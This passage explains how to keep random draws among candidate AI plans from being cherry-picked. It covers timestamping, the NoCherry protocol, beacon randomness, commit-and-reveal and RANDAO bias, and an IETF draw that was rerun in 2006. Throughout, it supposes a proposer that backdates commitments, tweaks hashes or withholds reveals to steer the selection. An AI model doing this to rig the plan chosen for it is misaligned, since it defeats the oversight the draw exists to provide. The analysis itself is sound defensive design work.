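Publishing the evidence widely reduces the need to trust one authority. Bayer and colleagues describe a service that chains the hashes it receives so nobody can later insert, replace or delete an entry. They also show how to combine many hashes in a Merkle tree and print only the root in a newspaper. The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and has printed its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020). A forger would have to alter the copies of the newspaper held in libraries to backdate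 a record. But a daily newspaper can only date a record to the day, so the draw has to take place after the paper appears.

OpenTimestamps uses the Bitcoin blockchain in place of the newspaper. Todd explains in *OpenTimestamps announcement* that its servers combine any number of hashes into a tree and place the root in a Bitcoin transaction. The finished proof is a list of operations that leads from the file to the header of a Bitcoin block. A checker can repeat these operations without trusting the servers, but does have to trust the Bitcoin network. To add a record to an old block, a forger would have to rebuild that block and every later one faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

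Bitcoin's timestamps are only approximate. Todd considers a block's stated time very likely to be right to within two or three hours, even if a sizeable minority of block producers try to falsify it, and almost certainly right to within a day. An operator who relies on OpenTimestamps should therefore leave at least a day between registration and the draw. The service also issues a provisional timestamp in about a second, but until the Bitcoin proof is ready, anyone relying on that timestamp has to trust the server to obtain the proof.

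A Bitcoin timestamp does not show that only one version of a record exists. Todd gives the example of a dispute over what a colleague wrote in a chat last year. Anyone who had foreseen the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the chat and later produced the more useful one. A proposer could do the same with differently ordered lists of plans, since it always knows in advance that the order will matter.

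An append-only transparency log can reveal the other versions if every record for a decision has to carry the same label, because anyone who searches the log will then find all eight lists. The best-known logs record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. The log's operator adds each new entry to a Merkle tree and signs the new root. The operator can then prove that a given entry is in the tree, and that a newer tree still contains everything in an older one. A checker who saved a root before the draw can verify that the record was already there without relying on the log's timestamps. Someone who arrives later has to trust either those timestamps or a person who saved a root.

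This works only if everyone sees the same log. A dishonest log operator could keep two trees, one with the original list for most visitors and another with a substitute list for a particular checker. Each tree would pass every test on its own. This is called a split view, and people can discover it only by comparing the roots they received, so a log needs independent observers who regularly compare roots.

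The operator can also register the record with several independent servers and collect a signed receipt from each. Backdating the record then requires the cooperation of every server whose receipt the checker demands. Bayer and colleagues describe a scheme that picks witnesses at random from a pool, using the document's hash as the seed, so that its maker cannot choose witnesses who will collude. If the scheme picks only a few witnesses, a proposer can defeat it by making trivial edits, such as adding a comma, until the hash selects witnesses it controls. For example, if the proposer controls a tenth of the pool and the scheme picks three witnesses, about one version of the record in 1,000 will get three that it controls, so a few thousand tries will probably be enough. The checker can prevent this search by fixing the list of required servers in advance.

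| Method | Whom the checker trusts about the time | How backdating could succeed | How different people could get different records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority | The authority and anyone with access to its key | The authority lies, or a thief uses the key | The operator obtains several tokens and shows one |
| Bitcoin | The network as a whole | A block's time is wrong by hours, or a forger rebuilds the chain | The operator timestamps several records and shows one |
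| Transparency log | The log's operator, or someone who saved a root before the draw | The operator misstates the time and nobody saved a root | The operator shows different trees to people who never compare roots |
| Several servers | At least one of the required servers | All the required servers collude | The servers accept several records for the same decision |

All these proofs weaken over time, because signing keys expire and hash functions that are sound today may fail, as MD5 did. Bayer and colleagues recommend renewing a timestamp with a better method before the old method breaks. The new timestamp has to cover both the record and the old certificate. If it covers only the certificate and the old hash function later fails, a forger could attach that certificate to a different record with the same hash.

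### How NoCherry works

NoCherry, a sampling protocol that Karamuk and colleagues published in November 2026, registers each commitment with several servers. It is designed to let people disclose a sample of their private data without suspicion of cherry-picking. If it were applied to AI plans, the data set would be the candidate set. With eight plans and a sampling rate of one in eight, the protocol selects exactly one.

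The data holder, here the operator of the plan draw, prepares the commitment, and independent servers register it. The drand quicknet beacon provides the random value, and a checker later examines the receipts. The servers never see the contents of the unselected items.

A draw proceeds as follows:

1. The operator puts the salted hashes, their number and the sampling settings into a commitment. The commitment also contains the number of the current beacon round, called the anchor round *a*. The operator signs everything and sends it to all the servers at once.
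2. Each server checks the signature, notes the arrival time on its own clock and decides whether to accept the commitment.
3. When the beacon publishes the value of round *a* + 2, each accepting server uses it to compute the selection. The server returns a signed receipt with the commitment, the arrival time, the beacon value and the selected items.
4. The operator discloses the selected items with their salts. A checker can then verify the signatures and repeat the selection without contacting any server.

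Let T(r) be the scheduled time of round r, and t the arrival time on the server's clock. The server accepts the commitment only if both of these conditions hold:

T(a) ≤ t + 1 second

T(a + 2) > t + 1 second

The upper condition rejects commitments whose anchor round lies in the future, which would make the server wait. Security depends on the lower condition, which requires the commitment to arrive at least a second before the deciding value is due. If it arrives too late, the server must reject it and may not switch to another round.

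Quicknet's rounds are three seconds apart, so if round *a* is due at 12:00:00, round *a* + 2 is due at 12:00:06. The server accepts arrivals from 11:59:59 until just before 12:00:05. An operator who signs at 12:00:00 has five seconds to reach every server, and one who signs just before 12:00:03 has two. If the protocol used round *a* + 1 instead, the window would close at 12:00:02, and anyone who signed in the last second before the next round would always be too late.

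The proof that registration comes before the draw is short. Assume that the server's clock is wrong by at most one second. The true arrival time is then no later than t + 1 second, and the server accepts only if t + 1 second is earlier than T(a + 2):

true arrival time ≤ t + 1 second < T(a + 2)

The commitment therefore reached the server before the beacon value was due. Nobody could have known the result by then unless enough of the beacon's operators colluded to produce the value early. The accepting servers also agree on the round without communicating, because the signed commitment contains *a* and the rule always adds two.

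One honest server is enough to prove that the commitment came before the draw, if the checker requires a receipt from every server on a list fixed in advance. Suppose there are three servers and the proposer controls two. Those two can sign any arrival time, but the third signs only if the commitment arrived in time. The checker doesn't need to know which server is honest. This protection disappears if the operator can choose the servers after the draw, because anyone can set up their own server.

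Even an honest server needs an accurate clock. If the deciding value is due at 12:00:06 and the server's clock is three seconds slow, the clock will show 12:00:04 when the true time is 12:00:07. The server will then accept a commitment one second after the value was due, which is long enough for the comma trick.

### Why the anchor number proves no signing time

The anchor round records when the committer claims to have made the commitment, but it doesn't prove that claim. The beacon's schedule is public, so anyone can work out the number of any past or future round.

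Suppose a proposer starts cheating at 12:10. It enters the number of the round due at 12:00:00 as the anchor, looks up the beacon value from 12:00:06, and varies the list until that value selects the plan it favours. It then signs the commitment. An honest server would reject the commitment because its clock would read 12:10, but a colluding server records the arrival time as 12:00:02. Every signature is valid, the selection follows from the beacon value, and the arrival time meets both conditions. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that a checker cannot detect this from a single receipt.

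They suggest that the operator could sign the beacon value of round *a* as well as its number. Nobody knows the value before the round, so this would prove, without relying on any server, that the operator signed at 12:00:00 or later. It would also shorten the time for registration, because the operator would have to wait for the value to arrive. But it would not stop the trick at 12:10, because anyone can still copy the 12:00:00 value then.

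To prevent backdating even if all the servers give false information, the operator needs separate proof that the commitment existed before round *a* + 2. Karamuk and colleagues list outside timestamping as future work, mentioning RFC 3161 and OpenTimestamps. An RFC 3161 token accurate to well under a second could fit into the six-second gap, but it requires trusting another authority. A Bitcoin timestamp may be off by hours, so an operator using one would have to schedule the deciding round a day or more after registration.

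### Tests with three servers

Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor rule with three servers on a local test system and the live beacon. They staggered the submissions so that the last server received a commitment up to three seconds after the first.

For comparison, they also ran 420 trials without an anchor, in which each server used the next round after the commitment reached it. The servers chose different rounds in 211 of these trials, and in 208 of those the two rounds also selected different items. When the first and last arrivals were one second apart, the servers chose different rounds in 19 of 60 trials. When the arrivals were three seconds apart, they did so in all 60. This fits the expected rate, since the beacon ticks every three seconds and an interval of σ seconds therefore has a σ/3 chance of containing a tick.

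An operator could exploit such a split if a checker accepted a receipt from any one of three servers. The operator could send the same record to each server in a different round and keep the best result. With eight plans, three draws instead of one would raise a favoured plan's chance of selection from 12.5% to 33%.

The researchers ran 630 trials with the anchor and made 1,890 submissions. The servers accepted 807 of these, always used round *a* + 2 and never disagreed about the round. Most of the 1,083 rejections were intentional, as 1,006 came from the 420 trials in which the client waited between one and six seconds after choosing its anchor.

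How often the servers accepted an immediate submission depended on how the client set the anchor:

| Source of the anchor | Submissions accepted | Trials accepted by all three servers |
|---|---|---|
| The latest round reported by a public relay | 147 of 210 (70%) | 39 of 70 (56%) |
| The later of the relay's round and the round calculated from the client's clock | 406 of 420 (97%) | 126 of 140 (90%) |

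In 57 of 490 requests, the relay, a server that passes on beacon values, returned a "latest" round that was at least five seconds old, so no server could accept it as an anchor. With the clock-based method, submissions failed only when the arrivals were 2.5 to 3 seconds apart.

The right-hand column matters more for a plan draw, because a checker who demands all three receipts must treat an incomplete set as a failure. Even the better method failed in one trial out of ten, although the long artificial delays caused all of these failures. A non-urgent plan draw could avoid most of these failures by using a later round. For example, adding 1,200 to the anchor instead of 2 would give the operator about an hour to reach every server.

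The tests confirm that the software follows the rule, at least on a local system. They did not measure internet delays or drift between clocks, so it is still an assumption that a server's clock stays within one second of the correct time.

### Dice after the ballots

Election officials have much more experience with making a commitment before a random draw. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly selected paper ballots with the reported results. If the reported winner is wrong, the audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of leading to a full hand count. Texas began its first such audit in November 2026, and state officials there say 16 states already use the method (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). In Georgia, randomly picked state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice that month to start audits in 20 counties (WSB-TV, 2026, *Georgia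 election 2026*).

The ballots and the machine's records have to be final before auditors roll the dice to choose a sample. Suppose a county has 100,000 ballots and someone has altered the electronic records of 5,000 of them. If the records are final, a random sample of 200 ballots would miss every altered record less than once in 28,000 audits. But if the culprit learns which 200 ballots the auditors will examine and can still edit the records, they need only correct the few altered ones in the sample. The auditors would then find that every sampled ballot matches its record, even though almost 5,000 false records remain in the count.

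Colorado has audited every election in this way since 2017. Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024) sets out the timetable. Each county keeps a ballot manifest, which lists the batches of ballots, the number of cards in each and the containers that hold them. Most of the preparation concerns this manifest and the cast vote records, the voting system's reading of each individual ballot:

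| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 32 days before the election | The state publishes the risk limit, the highest permitted chance that the audit misses a wrong outcome (at most 5% for statewide contests in audits that compare individual ballots) |
| Friday after the election, 5 p.m. | The state chooses the contests to audit |
| Day 10 after the election, 2 p.m. | Counties submit their manifests and vote records, with a hash of each file |
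| Day 13 | The state holds a public meeting to roll the dice, then publishes the seed and the selected ballots |

Before submitting, a county must check that the number of vote records equals the number of cards in the manifest. This prevents someone from leaving ballots out of one list but not the other. At the meeting, randomly chosen members of the public take turns rolling a ten-sided die until they have at least 20 digits. A published random number generator turns these digits into a list of ballots. An audit board with members from different parties then retrieves the paper ballots and reports the votes on them. The audit continues until it meets the risk limit or ends in a full hand count.

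The state kept to this timetable after the election of 4 November 2025. The Colorado Secretary of State reported that counties counted ballots until 14 November and that the public meeting followed on 17 November. That three-day gap leaves far more room for slow clocks and late files than the gap of seconds in NoCherry.

Colorado's rule requires the counties to send the files and hashes to the state but does not require anyone to publish the hashes before the dice roll. Voters therefore have to trust the state about when the files arrived, much as a checker has to trust a single timestamping authority. If a county and the state colluded, they could replace a file and its hash after the meeting. Publishing the hashes on day 10 would let any voter save a copy and notice the change. An operator of an AI plan draw can do the same with almost no downside, since a salted hash of the commitment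 record discloses none of the plans.

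## What the random number must satisfy: unpredictability, unbiasability and public verifiability

Proof that the candidate list was recorded before the draw protects the draw only if the random number is also sound. The proof doesn't help if the beacon's number leaked to the proposer in advance. The people who run the beacon could also wait until the list is public and then publish a number that suits them. A public random number therefore has to be impossible to predict or steer, and anyone must be able to check it.

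### The requirements as games

Cryptographers usually define a requirement of this kind as a game. They specify what a cheat knows, what it is allowed to do and what counts as winning. The requirement holds if no cheat with realistic computing power wins noticeably more often than it would by chance.

**Unpredictability** means that the proposer, who writes the candidate set, can't predict the seed before the freeze deadline, even with help. Suppose the proposer and its helpers see everything published before the deadline, including all earlier beacon values, and name a set Y of values that they expect to contain the seed. If the seed has ℓ bits, a blind guess succeeds with probability |Y|/2^ℓ, so the seed is predictable if they can do noticeably better. Even partial knowledge can help the proposer. For example, suppose the rule picks one of eight positions, counting from 1, by the seed's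 remainder after division by 8. If the proposer learns only that the seed will be even, it knows that position 1, 3, 5 or 7 will win, and putting its favoured plan in one of them doubles that plan's chance to 25%.

The seed needs to be unpredictable to the proposer only until the freeze deadline. Learning it even a second later does no harm, because the proposer can no longer change the record.

**Unbiasability** means that whoever produces the seed, such as the operators of a beacon or the people who each contribute part of the seed, cannot get a favoured plan selected noticeably more often than an honest seed would select it. With eight equally likely plans, an honest seed selects each one 12.5% of the time. Unbiasability must hold even after the record is public, when the producers can see which seed value selects which plan.

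**Public verifiability** lets outsiders detect cheating by either party. It requires that the operator of the draw cannot get a checker, who has the published data but no access to the operator's machines, to accept a seed that did not come from the named source or a plan that the seed does not select. Verifiability also protects honest people from false accusations. NIST points out that when an audit uses a beacon, the auditors cannot steer the selection, the people under audit cannot know it in advance, and nobody can plausibly accuse either group of having done so.

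### How the definitions compare

Researchers divide these requirements in different ways. *Scalable Bias-Resistant Distributed Randomness* (Syta, Jovanovic and colleagues, 2017) describes protocols that let hundreds of servers produce random numbers together. *SoK* (Choi, Manoj and Bonneau, 2023), a survey of such systems, gives more formal definitions. In *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026), Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues start from a different worry, that a random number may be correct but old.

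| | Syta and colleagues | Choi and colleagues | Yeoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Nobody learns anything about the output until the servers reveal their shares | Nobody can predict any property of the output; the definition specifies how long before publication | Two runs with the same inputs give different outputs, apart from chance matches |
| Steering | The output is uniformly random whatever the attacker does | Nobody can tell an attacked output from an honest one | The output is statistically close to the intended distribution |
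| Checking | A transcript convinces outsiders | Not a separate property | A public transcript convinces outsiders |
| Delivery | An honest client gets an output | The output is almost never missing | An honest run gives a valid output |

Syta and colleagues distinguish an unbiased number from an unbiasable one. Each completed run of a protocol may give a uniform result. But if an attacker can see where a run is heading and make it fail, and the others then start again, the number they finally accept is still biased in the attacker's favor.

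Choi and colleagues define unbiasability by comparing two hypothetical runs. In one, an attacker who has written down a strategy takes over some of the participants and carries it out. In the other, every participant is honest. A judge who has read the strategy receives the output of one run and must say which run produced it. Suppose the strategy is to make plan 3 win, and it succeeds 23% of the time. A judge who answers "attacked" whenever plan 3 wins will give that answer in 23% of attacked runs and 12.5% of honest ones. The difference, about 11 percentage points, measures the attacker's advantage, which must be negligible for the source to count as unbiasable. The definition also covers bias that only the holder of a secret key could recognise.

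Choi and colleagues show that the requirements overlap. If nobody can predict anything about a number right up to its publication, nobody can steer it either, since someone who steers a number knows something about it in advance. An unbiasable source must also be reliable, because an attacker who can make it fail can change the result. But a plan draw needs unpredictability only until the freeze deadline. This weaker requirement doesn't prevent someone from steering the seed between the deadline and its publication, so the draw needs unbiasability as well.

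Yeoh and colleagues add freshness because of a weakness in verifiable random functions, a common source of public randomness. In these functions, the holder of a secret key computes an output from an input and attaches a proof that the calculation is correct. Once the holder has published the matching public key, each input has exactly one valid output, so the holder cannot choose the result. But the holder can compute the output for any input in advance and pass it to a proposer. Verifying the proof would not reveal this leak, because the proof shows only that the number is correct, not that it was secret until the deadline.

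One protocol tries to prove freshness with a quantum computer. It derives a set of random quantum circuits from the latest block of a blockchain, and the quantum computer has to run them and post its measurements within a time limit. Outsiders then score the measurements against the circuits. The proof assumes that an ordinary computer could fake a good score only by simulating the circuits, which should take too long. Checking the score also takes a lot of computation. For most plan draws, a beacon run by many independent parties is likely to be more practical.

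### Three sources that each fail one requirement

It is possible to meet any two of the requirements and fail the remaining one:

| Source | Unpredictable until the deadline | Unbiasable | Publicly verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of pi, or an old beacon value | No | Yes | Yes |
| Commit-and-reveal with a participant who may stay silent | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sound generator in the operator's own building | Yes | Yes | No |

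Nobody can change the digits of pi, and anyone can look them up, but they are predictable. Suppose a record specifies the first five digits after the decimal point, 14159, as the seed. Dividing by 8 leaves a remainder of 7, which selects position 8, and a proposer knows this before writing the first plan. Yesterday's beacon value is also known in advance, however carefully its operators produced it. If the operator can also choose which old value to use, the source is biasable as well.

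If the operator is honest, a good hardware generator in the operator's building may produce a number that is unpredictable and free of influence. But outsiders receive only the number, so they cannot tell whether it came from the generator or whether the operator typed it in after looking at the list of candidate plans.

Statistical tests cannot show that a random beacon is unpredictable. Choi and colleagues describe a dishonest beacon that encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key and publishes the results. Nobody without the key can tell this output from true randomness, but anyone who has it can compute next year's values today. The operator of a plan draw could run such a beacon for years and pass every test of randomness.

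Commit-and-reveal needs a closer look, because many public beacons developed from it.

### When the last participant stays silent

The simplest way for several parties to produce a seed is to each announce a number and add the numbers together. If one of the numbers is random and independent of the others, the sum is random too. But the last party can choose its number after hearing the others, which lets it produce whatever total it wants.

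Commit-and-reveal prevents this by making participants commit to their numbers before revealing them. Each participant picks a long random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the participants reveal their numbers, and everyone checks them against the hashes, so nobody can swap in a different number after committing. The revealed numbers determine the seed. If at least one participant picks a number at random and keeps it secret until the deadline, nobody can predict the result.

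The last participant can still refuse to reveal its number. By then it has seen all the others, so it can compute the seed before anyone else. Suppose the draw has eight plans, the seed is a hash of all the revealed numbers, and anyone who stays silent is left out. The last participant can compare the seeds with and without its number and pick the one it prefers. Choosing between two draws raises its favoured plan's chance from 12.5% to 23.4%.

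If the rule calls for a new draw instead, the participant does not know in advance what result withholding its number will produce. It reveals its number if its favourite has won and otherwise withholds it to force a second draw. This strategy gives the same 23.4%. With no limit on new draws, it can keep withholding its number until the favourite wins.

Several colluding participants have more options. If the last k people to reveal work together, each can speak or stay silent, which gives them 2^k possible seeds:

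| Colluding participants at the end | Seeds to choose from | Chance of getting the favoured plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 23.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 41.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 65.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 88.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 98.6% |

These figures assume that a hash combines the numbers. Plain addition gives colluders more control. Suppose the participants add their numbers and take the remainder after division by 8, and three colluders have committed to 1, 2 and 4. The colluders can shift the total by any amount from 0 to 7 by choosing which of their numbers to leave out, so they are certain to get whichever of the eight plans they want. Hashing the total together with the record, as in NIST's formula, makes the results unrelated again and lowers that chance to 65.6%.

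When a participant does not supply a number, nobody can prove that the omission was deliberate. Choi (2025) explains in *Distributed Randomness in Adversarial Settings* that other participants cannot distinguish a strategic refusal from a broken internet connection. Everyone can still verify that the number is missing, so the scheme remains publicly verifiable in the sense that outsiders can repeat the calculation.

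### Ethereum's RANDAO

The best-studied case is Ethereum, a blockchain that uses its own random value, called RANDAO, to decide who may add the next blocks. Participants called validators lock up money as a stake. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, with 32 slots in each epoch, and draws a validator for each slot with probability proportional to stake.

A validator that adds a block also signs the current epoch number, and Ethereum mixes a hash of that signature into RANDAO. Each validator has only one valid signature for a given epoch, so its only choice is whether to add its block or skip the slot. Skipping leaves the RANDAO value unchanged and forfeits the block reward. Someone who controls the last k slots of an epoch can compute 2^k possible final values and pick one, so controlling the last two slots gives a choice of four.

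Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated how much an attacker gains from the best possible strategy if everyone else follows the rules. The attacker in their model wants to add as many blocks as it can, so it skips a slot only when this is likely to bring more slots later. The middle column below gives their results. The right-hand column is a new calculation for a draw among eight plans, seeded with the RANDAO value at the end of an epoch. It assumes that the attacker will give up any number of block rewards to get its favoured plan.

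| Share of the stake | Share of slots under the best strategy | Chance of the favoured plan out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.048% | 13.1% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 13.8% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 15.6% |
| 30% | 31.45% | 18.3% |

The gains in slots look small because the attacker rarely controls the end of an epoch and gives up every block it skips. These limits constrain the attacker much less in a plan draw. For an attacker with 10% of the stake, the best strategy raises its share of slots by about 2%, but raises its chance of getting a favoured plan by about 10%.

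An attacker with a fifth of the stake controls the last five slots of an epoch about once every two weeks, and could then choose among at least 32 seeds. If the operator can wait for such an epoch before registering the record, the favoured plan wins about 99% of the time. Ethereum assigns an epoch's slots almost 13 minutes before the epoch ends, so the record has to name its epoch and become final before that assignment.

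Alpturer and Weinberg looked for signs of manipulation in the slots skipped over about 125,000 epochs, or roughly 18 months. Validators missed 0.95% of slots on average. The rate was higher at the start of an epoch, when validators have little time to react to their assignments, but not noticeably higher at the end. This is good evidence against regular manipulation, but it could not reveal an attack on a single plan draw, which might involve one skipped block.

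The value of cheating also depends on what the seed decides. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) reproduced the earlier figures, then varied the rewards. In one of its models, a run of five or more consecutive blocks earns a large bonus, for instance because it lets the validator manipulate a price. An attacker with 30% of the stake then earns a little over 10% more by manipulating the seed, compared with about 5% more when every block is worth the same. The models are illustrations, and such strategies are not yet common on Ethereum.

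Alpturer and colleagues also found that fines for skipping slots near the end of an epoch can make honest behaviour the best strategy. In their models, the fines have to outweigh rewards that come from Ethereum. The value of an AI plan comes from outside Ethereum, and the designers of the fines would not know its size.

### Dealing with a silent participant

The most direct remedy is a deposit that participants lose if they do not reveal their number. The amount needed depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the favoured plan is worth $1 million to the last participant. If the draw continues without the missing number, this participant may know that withholding it will select the favoured plan, so only a deposit of more than $1 million will deter them. If a refusal leads to a new draw among eight plans, withholding the number is worth an expected $125,000.

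Participants whose connection fails also lose their deposits. Choi warns that an attacker may block an honest participant's message, and considers deposits a poor fit for a public beacon whose uses nobody knows in advance.

Secret sharing prevents a participant from gaining anything by withholding its number. Before the reveal, each participant splits its number into pieces and gives one to each of the others. If someone then stays silent, enough of the others can combine their pieces to recover the missing number and continue. RandShare, a small-scale protocol by Syta and colleagues, tolerates three dishonest participants out of ten and needs four pieces to recover a number. This creates a new risk of prediction, because four colluding participants could recover everyone's number early. If they did so before the freeze deadline, they could tell a proposer which position would win.

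A delay function takes a known amount of time to compute, even on many computers at once. Unicorn, a protocol that uses one, needs no commitments. Participants publish their numbers openly during a fixed period, say ten minutes, and someone then runs the delay function on all of them, which takes longer than that period. The last participant sees the other numbers but cannot work out in time how its own will affect the result. With a modern delay function, anyone can check the result quickly. Choi and colleagues note that the protocol works even if all the participants but one are dishonest.

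Timed commitments apply the same idea only when a participant refuses to open its commitment, which the others can then force open with a long calculation. The participant who refused knows the seed at once, while everyone else has to wait. This is harmless in a plan draw as long as the freeze deadline came before the participants began to reveal their numbers. The deadline has to come before anyone could know the seed, which may be well before the seed is published.

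Delay functions slow down the draw, somebody has to run them, and an attacker with unusually fast hardware may finish early. But Bonneau (2025), in *Randomness beacons in theory and practice*, reports a proof that every protocol that remains secure against a dishonest majority needs a delay function in some form. Choi cites a 1986 theorem by the computer scientist Richard Cleve: in any coin-flipping protocol with r rounds, an attacker who controls at least half of the participants can bias the result by an amount on the order of 1/r. More rounds reduce the bias but never remove it, a limit that delay functions avoid.

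Lee and Gee (2025), in *Commit-Reveal²*, propose a less demanding measure, randomising who reveals last. Each participant hashes its secret twice and publishes the second hash. The participants then disclose the first hashes, which together determine the order in which they must reveal their secrets. With ten participants and one cheat, the cheat comes last in one draw out of ten, so its favourite among eight plans wins about 13.6% of the time instead of 23.4%. This assumes that the cheat cannot influence the order, but the last participant to disclose a first hash can work out the order beforehand and may refuse to disclose if it dislikes its place. Lee and Gee also require deposits and leave formal security proofs to future work.

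### NIST's hidden secret

A simpler worry is that a beacon run by a single institution may have a dishonest operator. In NIST's basic procedure, the seed is a hash of the published record S and the beacon value R. An operator who has read S can test possible values of R until one selects the plan the operator prefers, which takes eight attempts on average. The operator could also generate R early and tell an ally the result.

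NIST's refinement hides part of the seed from the beacon. NIST does not prescribe an exact formula, but a draw could work like this:

1. The operator of the draw chooses a long random secret s and includes a commitment to it in S.
2. After the freeze deadline, the beacon publishes R.
3. The operator computes the seed Z = Hash(S‖R‖s) and reveals s.
4. Outsiders check s against the commitment and repeat the calculation.

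The beacon operator does not know the secret s, so it cannot tell which plan a given R would select. The draw operator chose s before R existed, so it could not pick a value that favours a particular plan. This protection fails if the two operators collude. The secret must also be long enough that the beacon operator cannot guess it.

The refinement is in effect a commit-and-reveal scheme with two participants, in which the operator of the draw always goes last. Once R is public, only the operator can compute the result, and it can refuse to reveal s if it dislikes what it finds. What it gains depends on the rule for that case:

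| If the operator does not reveal the secret | What the operator gains |
|---|---|
| A new draw takes place | One refusal raises the favourite's chance from 12.5% to 23.4% |
| The seed becomes Hash(S‖R), without the secret | The operator knows both results and gets the same 23.4% |
| No plan is carried out | The favourite still wins 12.5% of draws, but the operator can block every other plan |

In the last case, the favourite may be the only plan the system ever carries out. NIST also allows the operator to keep s secret and publish a zero-knowledge proof that it used s correctly. This protects confidential data but does not solve the problem, because an operator can withhold a proof as easily as a number.

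The operator could instead share the secret among several independent trustees before R appears, or use a timed commitment that others can force open. Without either safeguard, the refinement makes sense only if people distrust the beacon more than the operator. They may if one government agency runs the beacon. If many organisations run it jointly, the refinement would guard against a large conspiracy but let a single party stop the draw.

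### Getting a seed at all

A seed must also be available when it is needed. This is a practical requirement, but it also affects fairness, since anyone who can make a draw fail may get another one. Bonneau includes availability among the basic goals of a beacon, along with preventing attackers from predicting or manipulating its output.

The drand beacon shows how availability competes with unpredictability. According to Bonneau, it had 20 nodes in March 2025, and 11 of them had to cooperate to produce a value. Ten silent nodes could therefore stop the beacon. Eleven colluding nodes could compute all its future values until the group changed its keys, though they could not alter any of them. Changing the threshold only moves the weakness:

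| Nodes needed, out of 20 | Nodes that can predict if they collude | Nodes that can stop the beacon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 15 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 6 |

A delay usually does less harm to a plan draw than a leak, because everyone notices when a beacon stops, but nothing in the published data shows that a proposer secretly knew the seed. This favours a fairly high threshold, unless the plans are urgent.

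Larger groups can keep both risks low, but they are slower. Syta and colleagues tested their protocol RandHound with 512 servers in groups of 32, and producing one random number took 240 seconds. They put the chance that dishonest servers could prevent a result at 0.08% at most, provided that fewer than a third of all participants are dishonest. Checking the result took about 76 seconds and required a 4-megabyte transcript.

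RandHound also gives each run a configuration that states the run's purpose and time. Honest servers refuse to join a second run with the same configuration until its time window has passed. If a run still fails to produce a number, the failure sets off an alarm and an investigation instead of a quiet second attempt.

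## Changing the set after the draw

People often notice mistakes in a published list only after the draw, such as two identical plans, a plan that should not have passed the check, or a missing plan. Even a small correction to the list can then change which plan wins, and anyone who knows the seed can work out the new winner before making the correction.

### What a single change does

In the earlier example with the seed 29319, the plan in position 8 of 8 wins. The rule divides the seed by the number of plans, so deleting one plan makes position 4 of 7 the winner. Deleting one of plans 1 to 4 moves every later plan up a place, which puts the original plan 5 in position 4. Deleting one of plans 5 to 8 leaves plan 4 where it was. Whoever chooses which plan to delete can therefore make either plan 4 or plan 5 win.

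Other changes offer different choices:

| Change after the draw | Winning position | Plans the operator can make win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 8 | Plan 8 |
| Delete one plan | 4 of 7 | Plan 4 or 5 |
| Delete two plans | 4 of 6 | Plan 4, 5 or 6 |
| Delete three plans | 5 of 5 | Plan 5, 6, 7 or 8 |
| Insert one plan | 7 of 9 | Plan 6, plan 7 or the new plan |
| Reorder the list | 8 of 8 | Any plan |

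An operator who is allowed to delete one plan after the draw can raise their favourite plan's chance of selection from 12.5% to 37.5%, averaged over all possible seeds, if that plan is in the middle of the list.

Tying the seed to the record, as in NIST's formula Hash(S‖R), makes this worse if people accept an amended record. Each deletion then produces a new seed and a new draw. The operator can try deleting each of the other seven plans, which, together with the original draw, gives the favourite about a 70% chance of being selected. The formula protects the draw only if checkers accept only the record the operator registered before the deadline.

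An outsider cannot distinguish an honest correction from a dishonest one. Suppose the operator discovers that plans 2 and 6 are identical. Removing a duplicate is reasonable, and there is no reason to keep one copy over the other. But the choice changes the result, because plan 5 wins if the operator removes plan 2 and plan 4 wins if they remove plan 6. An outsider can confirm that the two plans were identical, but cannot tell why the operator removed that particular copy, or whether they would have looked for duplicates if they had been happy with plan 8.

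### The IETF reruns its draw in 2006

The IETF faced this problem in August 2006, when Andrew Lange chaired its nominating committee. He had 69 volunteers for ten seats and used the number of shares traded in twelve companies on 15 August as the seed. The rules asked him to publish the list of volunteers at least a week before the draw. But some volunteers' eligibility was in dispute, so Lange gave the secretariat time to look into it, and his message with the list then got stuck in the secretariat's queue. As a result, the list came out together with the results (Lange, 2006). Number 8 on the list, whom the draw had not selected, was a sitting member of the Internet Architecture Board and therefore ineligible.

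On 30 August Lange announced that he would remove the name and run the draw again, using the same companies' share volumes from 31 August. Only two of the original ten members appeared in the second result Lange published. Richard Shockey, who had started the public discussion of the reset, lost his seat.

Deleting the name and keeping the original seed would have been just as disruptive. Repeating the calculation with Lange's published hashes and 68 names instead of 69 replaces eight of the ten members, even though the draw had not selected the deleted name. One of the new members would have been Eastlake, who wrote the selection method.

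Most of the argument took place in the IETF mailing list thread *Now there seems to be lack of communicaiton here* (2006). Brian Carpenter, then chair of the IETF, disclosed that he had advised Lange to reset the process because he saw no other way to be certain that the selection was unbiased. Eliot Lear gave the best reason for this view. His main concern was that the list came out late, since a chair who publishes the list and the results together could choose the sorting order after seeing the share volumes. Lange had sorted the volunteers by first name, and sorting by surname would have put different people in the winning positions. Lear did not suspect Lange of manipulation, but thought that a rerun was the best way to restore transparency.

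Shockey (2006) quotes a message from Jeffrey Hutzelman, who objected that nobody had been able to challenge the list before the seed was public. Hutzelman had considered asking for new random data even before the ineligible name became known. Shockey disagreed with how Lange had reached the decision but thought people should respect it.

Michael St Johns saw no harm in the ineligible name. He wrote on the IETF mailing list that if the draw had selected the board member, Lange could have struck the name and taken the eleventh person in the random order. An extra name does not give any eligible volunteer an advantage over another.

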